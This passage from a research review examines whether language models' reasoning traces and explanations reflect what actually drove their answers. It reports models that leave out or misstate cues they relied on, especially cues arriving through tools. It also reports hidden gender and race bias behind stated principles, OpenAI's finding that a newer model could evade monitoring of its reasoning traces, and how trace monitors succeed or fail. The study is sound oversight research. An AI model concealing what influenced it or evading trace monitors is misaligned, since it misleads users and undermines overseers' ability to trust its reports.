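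More fundamentally, the formula assumes that training has settled at a single best set of weights, which doesn't happen with large neural networks. The method actually estimates how the finished model would change if it trained a little more on z while otherwise staying close to its present behaviour. Grosse and colleagues tested their approximation against that quantity rather than against models trained without the document, which would have taken far too much computation.

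With those limits, their main result is that no single document had much influence on an answer. An influence of 1 would multiply the probability of an answer by about 2.7, and an influence of 0.1 would raise it by about 10%. Influences above 0.1 were rare, and none exceeded 1 for the eight answers they plotted. Influence was also spread unevenly. The top 1% of the millions of sequences, which is still many thousands of sources, accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question.

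Researchers disagree about how far to trust such estimates. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly, they suggest, because a change in a model's weights doesn't always produce a matching change in its behaviour. *DATE-LM* (2025) gives a more favourable result. The researchers planted false facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada, and then removed the ten examples per entity that each method ranked highest. After retraining, the models repeated the falsehoods less often when attribution methods had chosen the examples than when simpler methods had. A planted falsehood may be an easy case, though, because it has few sources, while a claim about the benefits of zinc has many.

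### Do the documents that state a fact matter most?

If remembered answers were "based on studies" in a straightforward way, the training documents that state a fact should affect the model's answer most. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, using a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training data. They tested 5,415 facts with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country".

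For each fact, the researchers selected ten passages with each of several methods. BM25, a standard search formula, looks for shared words, and Gecko looks for similar meaning. The researchers' own method, TrackStar, ranks passages by estimated influence. They then trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Facts for which the top ten included a passage stating the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability |
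|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The search methods were much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages affected the answer more than twice as much. In a separate test on Wikipedia, sentences already known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, and the sentences TrackStar selected raised it by 0.90%.

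Many of the influential passages mentioned only part of the fact. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California. The model had perhaps learned that the name is Ethiopian and guessed the capital. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, the top-ranked passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Some passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast description that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac began.

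A chatbot can therefore get an answer right by making a sensible guess, even when documents stating the fact exist. If a chatbot had said its answer about Alemayehu Shumye was "based on biographical sources", that would probably have been misleading.

However, the experiment measures which passages would change the finished model now, not which ones produced the original answer. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, more training on that passage may have no further effect, and the passage would then score low because the model had already learned from it. Chang and colleagues suspect that this happened with the most common facts. The comparison also favours TrackStar, because TrackStar calculates the effect of small changes to the finished model, and the extra training step is one such change.

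Later work supports a moderate version of the finding. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that Ruis and colleagues, using models with 7 and 35 billion weights, found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. They searched only a sample of the training data, which may have lowered the figure. In the retraining experiments, however, removing relevant documents did make facts harder to learn. Documents that state a fact therefore seem to matter as a group, but other texts matter too, often more than one would expect.

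Chang and colleagues compared models of three sizes and found that the training passages that influenced an answer were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had been trained for longer. Their largest model completed only about a third of the facts in the full set correctly. Today's chatbots are more capable, so they may depend more on texts that state what they claim.

A training document can state a claim without providing evidence for it. *Small edits, large models* (2026) traced influence throughout training, which avoids some problems of working backwards from the finished model. The training set had 236 documents, some with Wikipedia edits made as animal-welfare advocacy. For questions about animal welfare, those edits took all ten top places in the influence ranking, and did so again each time the researchers shuffled the training order. The set was too small to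 show how much influence such edits would have among trillions of tokens. But a model can clearly take its answer from people who were trying to persuade, and an advertisement for zinc lozenges could influence it in the same way.

### Teaching a model to name its source

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train a model with 1.1 billion weights to remember where it learned each fact. They wrote 100,000 documents about invented people, gave each document an identifier and inserted the identifiers into the training text. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and cite an identifier, and tested it on the other half.

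When the model answered correctly, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time. The identifiers contained parts of the people's surnames, which might have helped, but the model's first choice was still right 39.8% of the time when the identifiers were random digits. Putting the identifier only once, at the end of a document, helped little unless the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked, but it increased the training text by about 80%.

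Each fact in this experiment appeared in only one document, so a correctly cited document both supported the answer and was where the model had learned it. With real text, a model can cite a document that supports its answer but played no part in its learning that answer.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved to real documents from Wikipedia, the wider web and the arXiv collection of scientific papers. On questions about scientific papers, a model with 7 billion weights had a citation precision of 2.4% when the researchers only attached titles to the text. They raised this to 32.6% by adding generated questions and answers that linked facts to titles, which came to about seven times the length of the original documents.

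The accuracy of the answers hardly changed. A version of the model that skipped the training on these documents scored 65.9 out of 100 on the scientific questions, with a citation precision of 0.6%, while the fully trained model scored 66.6. The model could evidently answer most of these questions about as well before it learned which titles to cite. Huang and colleagues count a citation as correct if it matches the expected paper, and the citations did improve on that measure. But the training may mostly have taught the model which title goes with which claim, without changing where it got the claims. In that case, many of the new citations would be post-rationalised.

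GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 93.0 on the same questions but never cited the right paper. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers could restrict their own models to real titles but not GPT-4.1. Its citations were better on questions drawn from Wikipedia, with a precision of 23.0%, probably because a Wikipedia title is often the name of the subject.

There has been little other work of this kind. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on how models cite evidence. Only 25 dealt with knowledge stored in a model's weights, and 72% of those 25 papers evaluated existing models without trying to change them.

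### What an auditor could find out about zinc, and what the model could

An auditor who had the chatbot's weights and complete training data could check whether the data included the zinc trials. She could also count the news stories, forum posts and textbooks that discuss zinc and colds, and estimate the influence of each. With enough money, she could train smaller models without some of these kinds of text.

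She would still struggle to say which group the answer was based on. Suppose the model says "yes" with a probability of 0.92, and retraining without each group gives these results:

| Removed from the training data | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Trials and reviews | 0.91 |
| News stories | 0.90 |
| Forum posts | 0.91 |
| Textbooks | 0.91 |
| All four | 0.55 |

These numbers are an invented example of what the overdetermination described earlier could look like. The four separate drops add up to 0.05, while removing everything lowers the probability by 0.37. The influence formula would miss most of the combined effect because it estimates a group's effect by adding up the effects of its documents.

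With results like these, the auditor could reject "I based this on the trials" if it means that the trials made the difference. She could accept the safer wording from earlier, "texts I was trained on link zinc to shorter colds". She couldn't say whether the news stories and textbooks would have read differently if the trials had failed, although a historian of medicine might. But she could compare the chatbot's answers about many claims that research has upheld with its answers about many that it hasn't. ChatGPT's tendency to call failed business hypotheses true suggests that the connection to research can be weak.

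Unlike the auditor, the model doesn't have the training documents when it answers, and it can't compute their influence, which requires gradients for both the documents and the answer. It may have learned that people who write about zinc and colds often mention Cochrane, so if a user asks which study the answer came from, it can name Cochrane. That may be a good place for the user to look, but the model could have learned the association just as well from a news story as from the Cochrane review itself.

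## Planting hints and altering the written reasoning

Researchers can test the reasons a chatbot gives by adding a cue to the user's question and checking whether the chatbot mentions the cue when it changes its answer. This is much easier than changing the chatbot's training data.

The hopeful question about zinc described earlier is an example. Suppose a user writes, "I've sworn by zinc for years. Does it shorten colds?", and the chatbot replies, "Yes, studies show that it does." If the chatbot consistently answers a neutral version of the question more cautiously, then the user's belief changed the answer, and the reply didn't mention it.

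### Counting unmentioned cues

The hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Count how many of its reasoning traces mention the cue.

The result is a disclosure rate, an estimate of how often the model mentions a cue that it used. This rate must be corrected because models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 40 out of 100 questions, but would have switched to it on 10 of those if the researchers had asked again without the hint. The cue then explains about 30 switches. If 12 traces mention the cue, the disclosure rate is 12/30, or 40%, rather than 12/40, or 30%.

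Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, according to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay that criticizes how others have used the result. The feature affected the models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention it.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which write long traces before they answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint:

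- an opinion, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)";
- an earlier answer that the researchers wrote into the conversation as if the model had given it;
- a black square next to one option, after ten examples in which the square marked the answer;
- invented metadata that listed the answer;
- code that seemed to come from the program grading the test;
- a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

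Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, summarise the result as models disclosing their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. Such rates depend heavily on the model and the hint. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* scored written reasoning on whether it mentioned the hint and how fully it covered other relevant factors. With the Stanford professor hint, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7%, while Qwen 2.5 72B, an ordinary chat model, scored 43.9%. When the hint was unethically obtained information, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 percentage points higher than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

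In *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, an automated research system developed at Redwood Research repeated Chen's experiment on thirty models. Every model sometimes switched to a wrong answer because of a hint. The black squares led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a wrong answer on 24% of the eligible questions, but a user's mistaken opinion hardly ever did.

All thirty models disclosed hints more often when the hints were wrong than when they were right, with a median gap of about 34 percentage points. Part of this gap came from the scoring, which required a trace to rely on the hint as well as mention it. A trace that reasons its way to a right answer may mention the hint without clearly relying on it. Counting mentions alone reduced the gap to 21 points. In a separate check, the researchers dropped every question that a model sometimes answered correctly without the hint, and the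 gap was 19 points. This matters for zinc because the hopeful user is roughly right, and models seem least likely to mention a cue that leads them to a right answer.

The disclosure rates are less certain. Claude 3 Opus found much less disclosure in the traces of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 than Claude Opus 4.8 found in the same traces, and no independent labels showed which judge was right. For many newer models, outsiders can see only a summary of the trace. The summaries from the GPT-5.6 models rarely disclosed the hints the models followed, but the full traces might have mentioned them.

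### Cues that arrive through a tool

A chatbot with access to a user's email or notes can learn what she believes even if her question doesn't mention it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning a user's views this way affects disclosure. They gave 15 open models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with a cue to the user's preference. The cue was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

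They also set a stricter standard than earlier studies. A trace had to record a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference, because a trace can mention a preference once and then give reasons for it throughout without stating that the preference shaped the answer.

All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues also calculated how often a model follows a cue without recording it:

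unrecorded use = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half of the answers follow the cue and 40% of those record the decision to do so, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the cue without recording it. For each of the 15 models, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came from a tool.

Some of these answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, since each question had only two sides. To reduce this problem, the researchers included only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the cue. But if an answer still matched by coincidence, the trace was accurate in not giving the cue as a reason. Coincidental matches could explain part of the difference between the two channels, because answers followed tool cues somewhat less often. OLMo's 77 points deserve particular caution, since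 its answers seldom followed tool cues.

Even so, the difference appeared in every model. If a chatbot learns from a user's saved notes that she strongly believes in zinc, it is probably less likely to mention that this influenced its answer than if she had told it directly.

### Leaving out a cue and giving a false reason

A trace can leave out a cue without saying anything false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across many internal values, so a few sentences can't report all of it.

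They first repeated the hint test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the traces behind switched answers didn't mention the hint. They then tested whether those traces had nevertheless affected the answers. In the zinc example, let x be the neutral question and c the trace that the model writes for it. Let x′ be the question from the user who swears by zinc, and c′ the trace for that question. The cue can affect the answer directly or through the trace:

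direct effect = P(yes | x′, c) − P(yes | x, c)

effect through the trace = P(yes | x, c′) − P(yes | x, c)

To measure the second effect, researchers give the model the neutral question together with the trace it wrote for the user who stated a belief. If "yes" becomes more likely, the cue affects the answer partly through the trace, even if the trace never mentions the user's belief. With the Stanford professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found this effect for all three models on all three sets of questions.

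These traces therefore influenced the answer rather than just justifying one the model had already fixed. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* suggests why a trace might still leave out the cue. The sentences in a trace usually help the model reach its answer, and a sentence admitting the cue's influence may not help, so the model doesn't write it.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving something out is different from stating a falsehood. If the trace for the believer discusses real trials and those sentences make "yes" more likely, the trials are part of the basis. But the user's belief may have determined which trials the trace discussed and how favourably. If so, the reader sees reasons that influenced the answer but not why the model chose them over others. "Studies show that it does" is then incomplete because it leaves out a decisive factor, while "I went only by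 the studies" would be false.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b-it mentioned the hint at least once in 16 attempts on nearly 90% of questions. They take this as evidence that the model could report the hint but often left it out for brevity. However, a model that disclosed the hint in only one reply out of ten would have about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of disclosing it at least once in 16 attempts, and a user normally sees only one reply. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra attempts hardly made any of the three models more likely to mention the hint.

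The automatic judge used to detect mentions was also poor. When the researchers checked it by hand, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These errors make the disclosure rates unreliable but have little impact on the measured effect through the trace.

### When a model has to write the cue down

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating a model's written reasoning as a scratchpad rather than as a report. A model can understand the hint "the answer is (A)" without a scratchpad, but it may well need one if the hint is an email containing a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta, with a note to add four to the solution.

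METR gave models math problems that they couldn't solve without help, along with clues of varying difficulty, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three traces that may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. A second model, which saw the problem and the trace but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest solutions. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* reports a similar pattern in 11 models, which often followed simple hints without disclosing them but seldom did so with hints that required computation.

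These results are encouraging for anyone who monitors AI systems for complicated schemes. They are less helpful to someone asking about zinc, because "I've sworn by zinc for years" is a very simple cue. The cue's influence may also be harder to detect. A model given the answer to a hard mathematics problem will struggle to write a convincing derivation, but a paragraph about zinc trials would probably look much the same whether or not the model had based its answer on them.

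Under METR's "relaxed" standard, a trace also counts as faithful if it shows the main steps but gives a false account of where they came from. In one example, a clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the instruction to multiply 8 by 2 is described in the trace as coming from a dream. The trace reveals enough for a monitor to notice that something is wrong, but its stated basis is false.

Some of the hints in this research are also highly artificial. Few people include a grading program when they ask a question. METR had to write an unusual prompt to get models to use its clues reliably, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The disclosure rates therefore don't measure how often ordinary replies leave out a decisive influence. User opinions, emails and notes are much closer to ordinary use, and the experiments show that models can fail to mention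 those too.

### Cutting short and corrupting the trace

Researchers can also keep the question the same and edit the trace. In the earlier trace about zinc, several trials tested lozenges, their results varied, and the pooled estimate favoured zinc. If the model still answers "yes" after researchers delete everything but the first sentence, its answer didn't depend on the rest. If it still answers "yes" after they change the pooled estimate to show no benefit, the estimate written in the trace didn't decide the answer.

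Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried both on a model with 175 billion weights. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case, the answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

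The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model could answer 82% to 96% of the science questions without a trace, so it rarely needed one. Larger models generally depended less on their traces than smaller ones did.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole traces with rows of dots. The model did no better with the dots than with no trace, which suggested that it wasn't using the extra tokens for hidden computation. Newer models can use extra tokens this way. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites work by Greenblatt in which 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions with three linked steps. The counting had nothing to do with the questions, so reading it would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers.

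Jia and Mu examined how the difficulty of a task affects the result. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of the trace, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B-IT, the results were:

| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Corrupted step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
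| BBH (hard reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model followed the corrupted step more often on tasks that were harder for it. On the knowledge questions, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a subject called global facts.

Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the explained variation to difficulty and very little to the kind of error. This seems too strong, because on the hard arithmetic problems in BBH, changing a number misled the model 64.5% of the time, compared with less than 25% for misleading statements in words.

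An answer may stay the same because the model ignored its trace, or because it detected the error and corrected it, which requires reading the trace closely. Jia and Mu tried to separate these cases, but the share of unaffected continuations that seemed to ignore the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they instructed the model that judged them. The figures for wrong answers are much more reliable because they don't depend on this distinction.

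Overdetermination is a problem here too, since corrupting a trace about zinc may change nothing if the model also remembers the answer.

### Where the answer settles

A reasoning trace can determine the answer early and then continue for a long time. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) cut traces after every sentence and made the model answer at each point. It excluded traces for questions the model could answer correctly without one. For gpt-oss-20b, confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, and the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. The answer stayed the same after that sentence.

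How early this happened depended mostly on the model. Gemma-4-26B often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The researchers then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for competition mathematics problems, either before or after this point:

| Numbers changed | Answer kept: changes before the point | Answer kept: changes after the point |
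|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text in the reasoning trace has little or no effect, but it has little effect only when left alone. Heavily corrupting it still changed 28% of the answers, so the model was still using it.

The later text often contains doubts and apparent rechecking. A trace about zinc might reach "yes" in its third sentence and then continue, "Let me go over the trials again." A reader would think the answer was based partly on this second look, although the answer would have been the same without it. However, these experiments used mathematics, logic and science questions with definite answers, and a model may reach its answer differently when the evidence is disputed.

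### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". It said this was because its best earlier tests, including Chen's, relied on subtle misbehaviour that recent models no longer regularly showed. A test that plants hints, for example, can't detect their undisclosed influence if the model never follows them.

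*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes that explanation, because Sonnet 4.5 and every later Claude model it tested still followed hints. According to the post, Fabien Roger of Anthropic had pointed out the mistake, and Anthropic will probably correct the cards. Of the Claude models, Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, followed wrong hints most often. The test therefore still produces cases to examine, but the disagreement between judges remains a problem.

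OpenAI reports on *monitorability*, meaning how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading its trace. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the card released with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could evade monitoring of their traces, based largely on tests in which they were told to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits METR's results, in which models left out clues mainly when they could use them without writing anything down.

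Astra also uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal values through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes each word. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts said they worried less about Astra's own traces than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow the models' reasoning at all. METR's models disclosed complex clues because they had to work them out in writing. A model that could do the same work internally might omit complex clues as easily as simple ones.

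## Using the explanation to predict what the model does next

Suppose a chatbot reads about a 62-year-old patient, predicts heart disease and explains that the patient's age weighed heavily. If that is the real reason, a doctor who reads the explanation should expect the chatbot to be less inclined to predict heart disease for a 38-year-old with the same symptoms and test results. If the explanation doesn't help her predict the chatbot's next answer, she has little reason to think it is faithful.

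*Simulatability* measures how well someone can predict a model's outputs using its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, a reader predicts the answer that the explanation accompanies, which is easy if the explanation reveals the answer. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees a question, the answer and the explanation, and then predicts the answer to a changed question. The doctor's task is a counterfactual simulation, which, unlike a hint test, doesn't depend on the model following planted hints.

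### Measuring the gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families:

1. The model answered a question that had two possible answers, and explained its answer.
2. The researchers picked a similar question from the same dataset.
3. Another model, the predictor, guessed how the first model would answer the similar question. It guessed once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.
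4. The first model answered the similar question, which showed whether the guesses were right.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets describe people, and the model had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, an employee's departure, a high income or a bank customer's decision. The two questions in each of these pairs differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. The seventh dataset contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups.

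A predictor can often guess correctly without an explanation, so the researchers measured the share of its errors that the explanation removed. They call this *normalised simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor gets 70 of 100 answers right without the explanations and 79 with them. The explanations cut its errors from 30 to 21, so the gain is 9/30, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made the predictions worse.

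Averaged over five predictor models, explanations reduced prediction errors by amounts ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2's explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is about 35% fewer errors.

The predictors were guessing what the model would answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Gemma 3 27B was right only about half the time on the six datasets with known answers, yet its explanations produced a gain of 34.9%. Explanations can therefore help show how a model reaches its answers even when many of them are wrong.

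The gain varied widely between subjects. Across all the models, it was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the car dilemmas. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4%, so a predictor would have done better without its explanations.

Models also answer somewhat randomly, which limits how well anyone can predict them, but this accounts for only part of the shortfall. A predictor that always knew Qwen3 32B's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% produced by the model's explanations.

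Some of the gain may come from explanations making predictors less likely to expect a change, rather than from telling them how the model reaches its answers. When the model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. A paragraph defending the original answer might have this effect even if its reasons weren't the real ones. The two predictors that were best without explanations also benefited less from them. Applying the formula to their accuracies gives gains of about 23%, compared with 33% to 36% for the other three.

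Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the same pattern with general-knowledge questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Explanations raised a weaker model's prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. Some of this gain may come from the predictors guessing more often, since they could apparently decline to guess. Human participants, who were told to guess what the "robot" would say rather than what they believed themselves, also predicted better with explanations.

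### When the stated principle fails

In one of the car dilemmas, a car with failed brakes can either continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. Its stated reasons were that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people, and that pedestrians deserve special protection even when they cross illegally.

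The researchers then swapped the genders, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing. Both of GPT-5.2's reasons still applied, but this time it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also switched to swerving, though it had justified its first answer by a principle of not taking active measures to harm others.

In both versions, the two models chose the option that spared the women. This suggests that gender affected their choices. A single answer to each version can't rule out chance, but if the choices were random, the stated principles didn't decide them either.

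Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. For the ten models they list, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, with the smallest models doing worst. GPT-5.2's rate was 7.7%. The name is a little too strong, because an explanation counts even if every predictor was also wrong without it. Some of these cases may just be hard to predict.

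Across the income questions, changing a person's race, sex or age didn't make highly misleading explanations more common, although one case looked like hidden bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white woman who had never married, citing her executive job. It then predicted a low income for a black, divorced woman with the same job, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. The clearest increase was on the breast cancer questions, where highly misleading explanations were about 1.8 times as common when the second patient differed from the first in having had radiation therapy.

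### Would another model's explanation do as well?

A predictor might benefit from any sensible discussion of heart disease, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the gain for the top three models of each family:

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
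|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanation was always more useful than another model's for predicting what it would do next. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined, and Claude's on her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. When the researchers changed her description to add another degree and a few more years at the company, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude didn't. All five predictors got this right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

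Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer can't get, but the results don't require anything so strong. The other model was explaining its own answer and had never seen how the first model behaved. Two doctors can agree on a diagnosis for different reasons, so asking one is a poor way to learn the other's. A colleague who had watched the second doctor for years might explain that doctor's decisions as well as the doctor could.

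A model's explanation can also match its answer even if the model didn't examine how it reached that answer. If GPT-5.2 has learned to associate short service with resignations, that association will tend to influence its prediction and appear in its explanation, because the same weights produce both.

The table also shows that little of the gain is specific to the model. Another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the gain from the model's own. This shared gain isn't necessarily spurious, since different models may well use similar criteria, but it means that a gain of 35% doesn't measure how well the model knows itself.

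A fairer comparison would first train the outside predictor on the model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would this change your answer?* with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained both models on the same 23,944 examples to predict whether changing a prompt would change Qwen's behaviour, then repeated the experiment for Llama's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

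This doesn't settle the matter, because the models gave yes-or-no forecasts rather than explanations. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a study by Li and colleagues that found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models and planted hints, and they can't explain why the results differ. The comparison by Mayne and colleagues does establish that a model's explanation carries some information about that particular model.

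### Explaining odd behaviour

The model's answers about patients and employees are unusually easy to explain because each description has 8 to 13 features. An explanation that ranks the most important ones gives a predictor much of what it needs. Answers in an ordinary conversation are harder to explain because almost any word could have changed them.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". The function adds the second input to a random number below the first, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, for example as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names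 had evidently misled it.

The researchers collected many such cases, each with changes to the prompt that did or didn't affect the behaviour. They asked five predictor models which changes would affect it. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B didn't help the predictors beyond what they could learn from the conversation itself.

After the two models were trained on explanations that experiments had supported, their new explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

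These results don't contradict the gains on patients and employees, because Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviour that was surprising or mistaken. But people are perhaps most likely to ask a chatbot for its reasons when its answer surprises them, which may be when its explanation is least informative.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

Researchers can also ask the model itself to make the prediction. If a model classifies a film review as negative, for example, they can ask it to change as few words as possible so that it would classify the review as positive. They then give it the edited review and see whether its answer changes. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy used this test in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024).

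Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, adapted it for ten models with between 1 and 72 billion weights. Besides film reviews, they used a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how often the edits changed the model's own answer, averaged over three ways of asking:

| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
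|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama 3 | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen 2.5 | 51.4% | 93.6% |

On average, doubling a model's size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

Kalyvas and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models are better at finding what supports their decisions. However, a model can pass the test without any self-knowledge. Suppose it replaces "dull" with "engaging" and "predictable" with "surprising". Almost any competent reader would call the edited review positive, so the edit would probably change another model's answer too. The study didn't compare a model's edits with edits by other models, so larger models may do better mostly because they read and write better.

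One of the three ways of asking had the model name the words that had caused its answer before it edited them. With Qwen2.5-32B and the film reviews, the explanations became more plausible, as the share of edits that fell on passages human annotators considered important rose from 42.5% to 60.2%. They also became less faithful, as the edits changed the model's answer in 82.4% of cases instead of 92.0%. For some smaller models, naming the words first improved both measures.

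Matton and colleagues, in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), tested whole concepts instead of words. A language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's age, and the researchers change one at a time. They then compare the concepts that affect the answer with those the explanation presents as important. Mayne and colleagues report that Matton's team found models less faithful on ethical issues, which fits the low gain on the car dilemmas.

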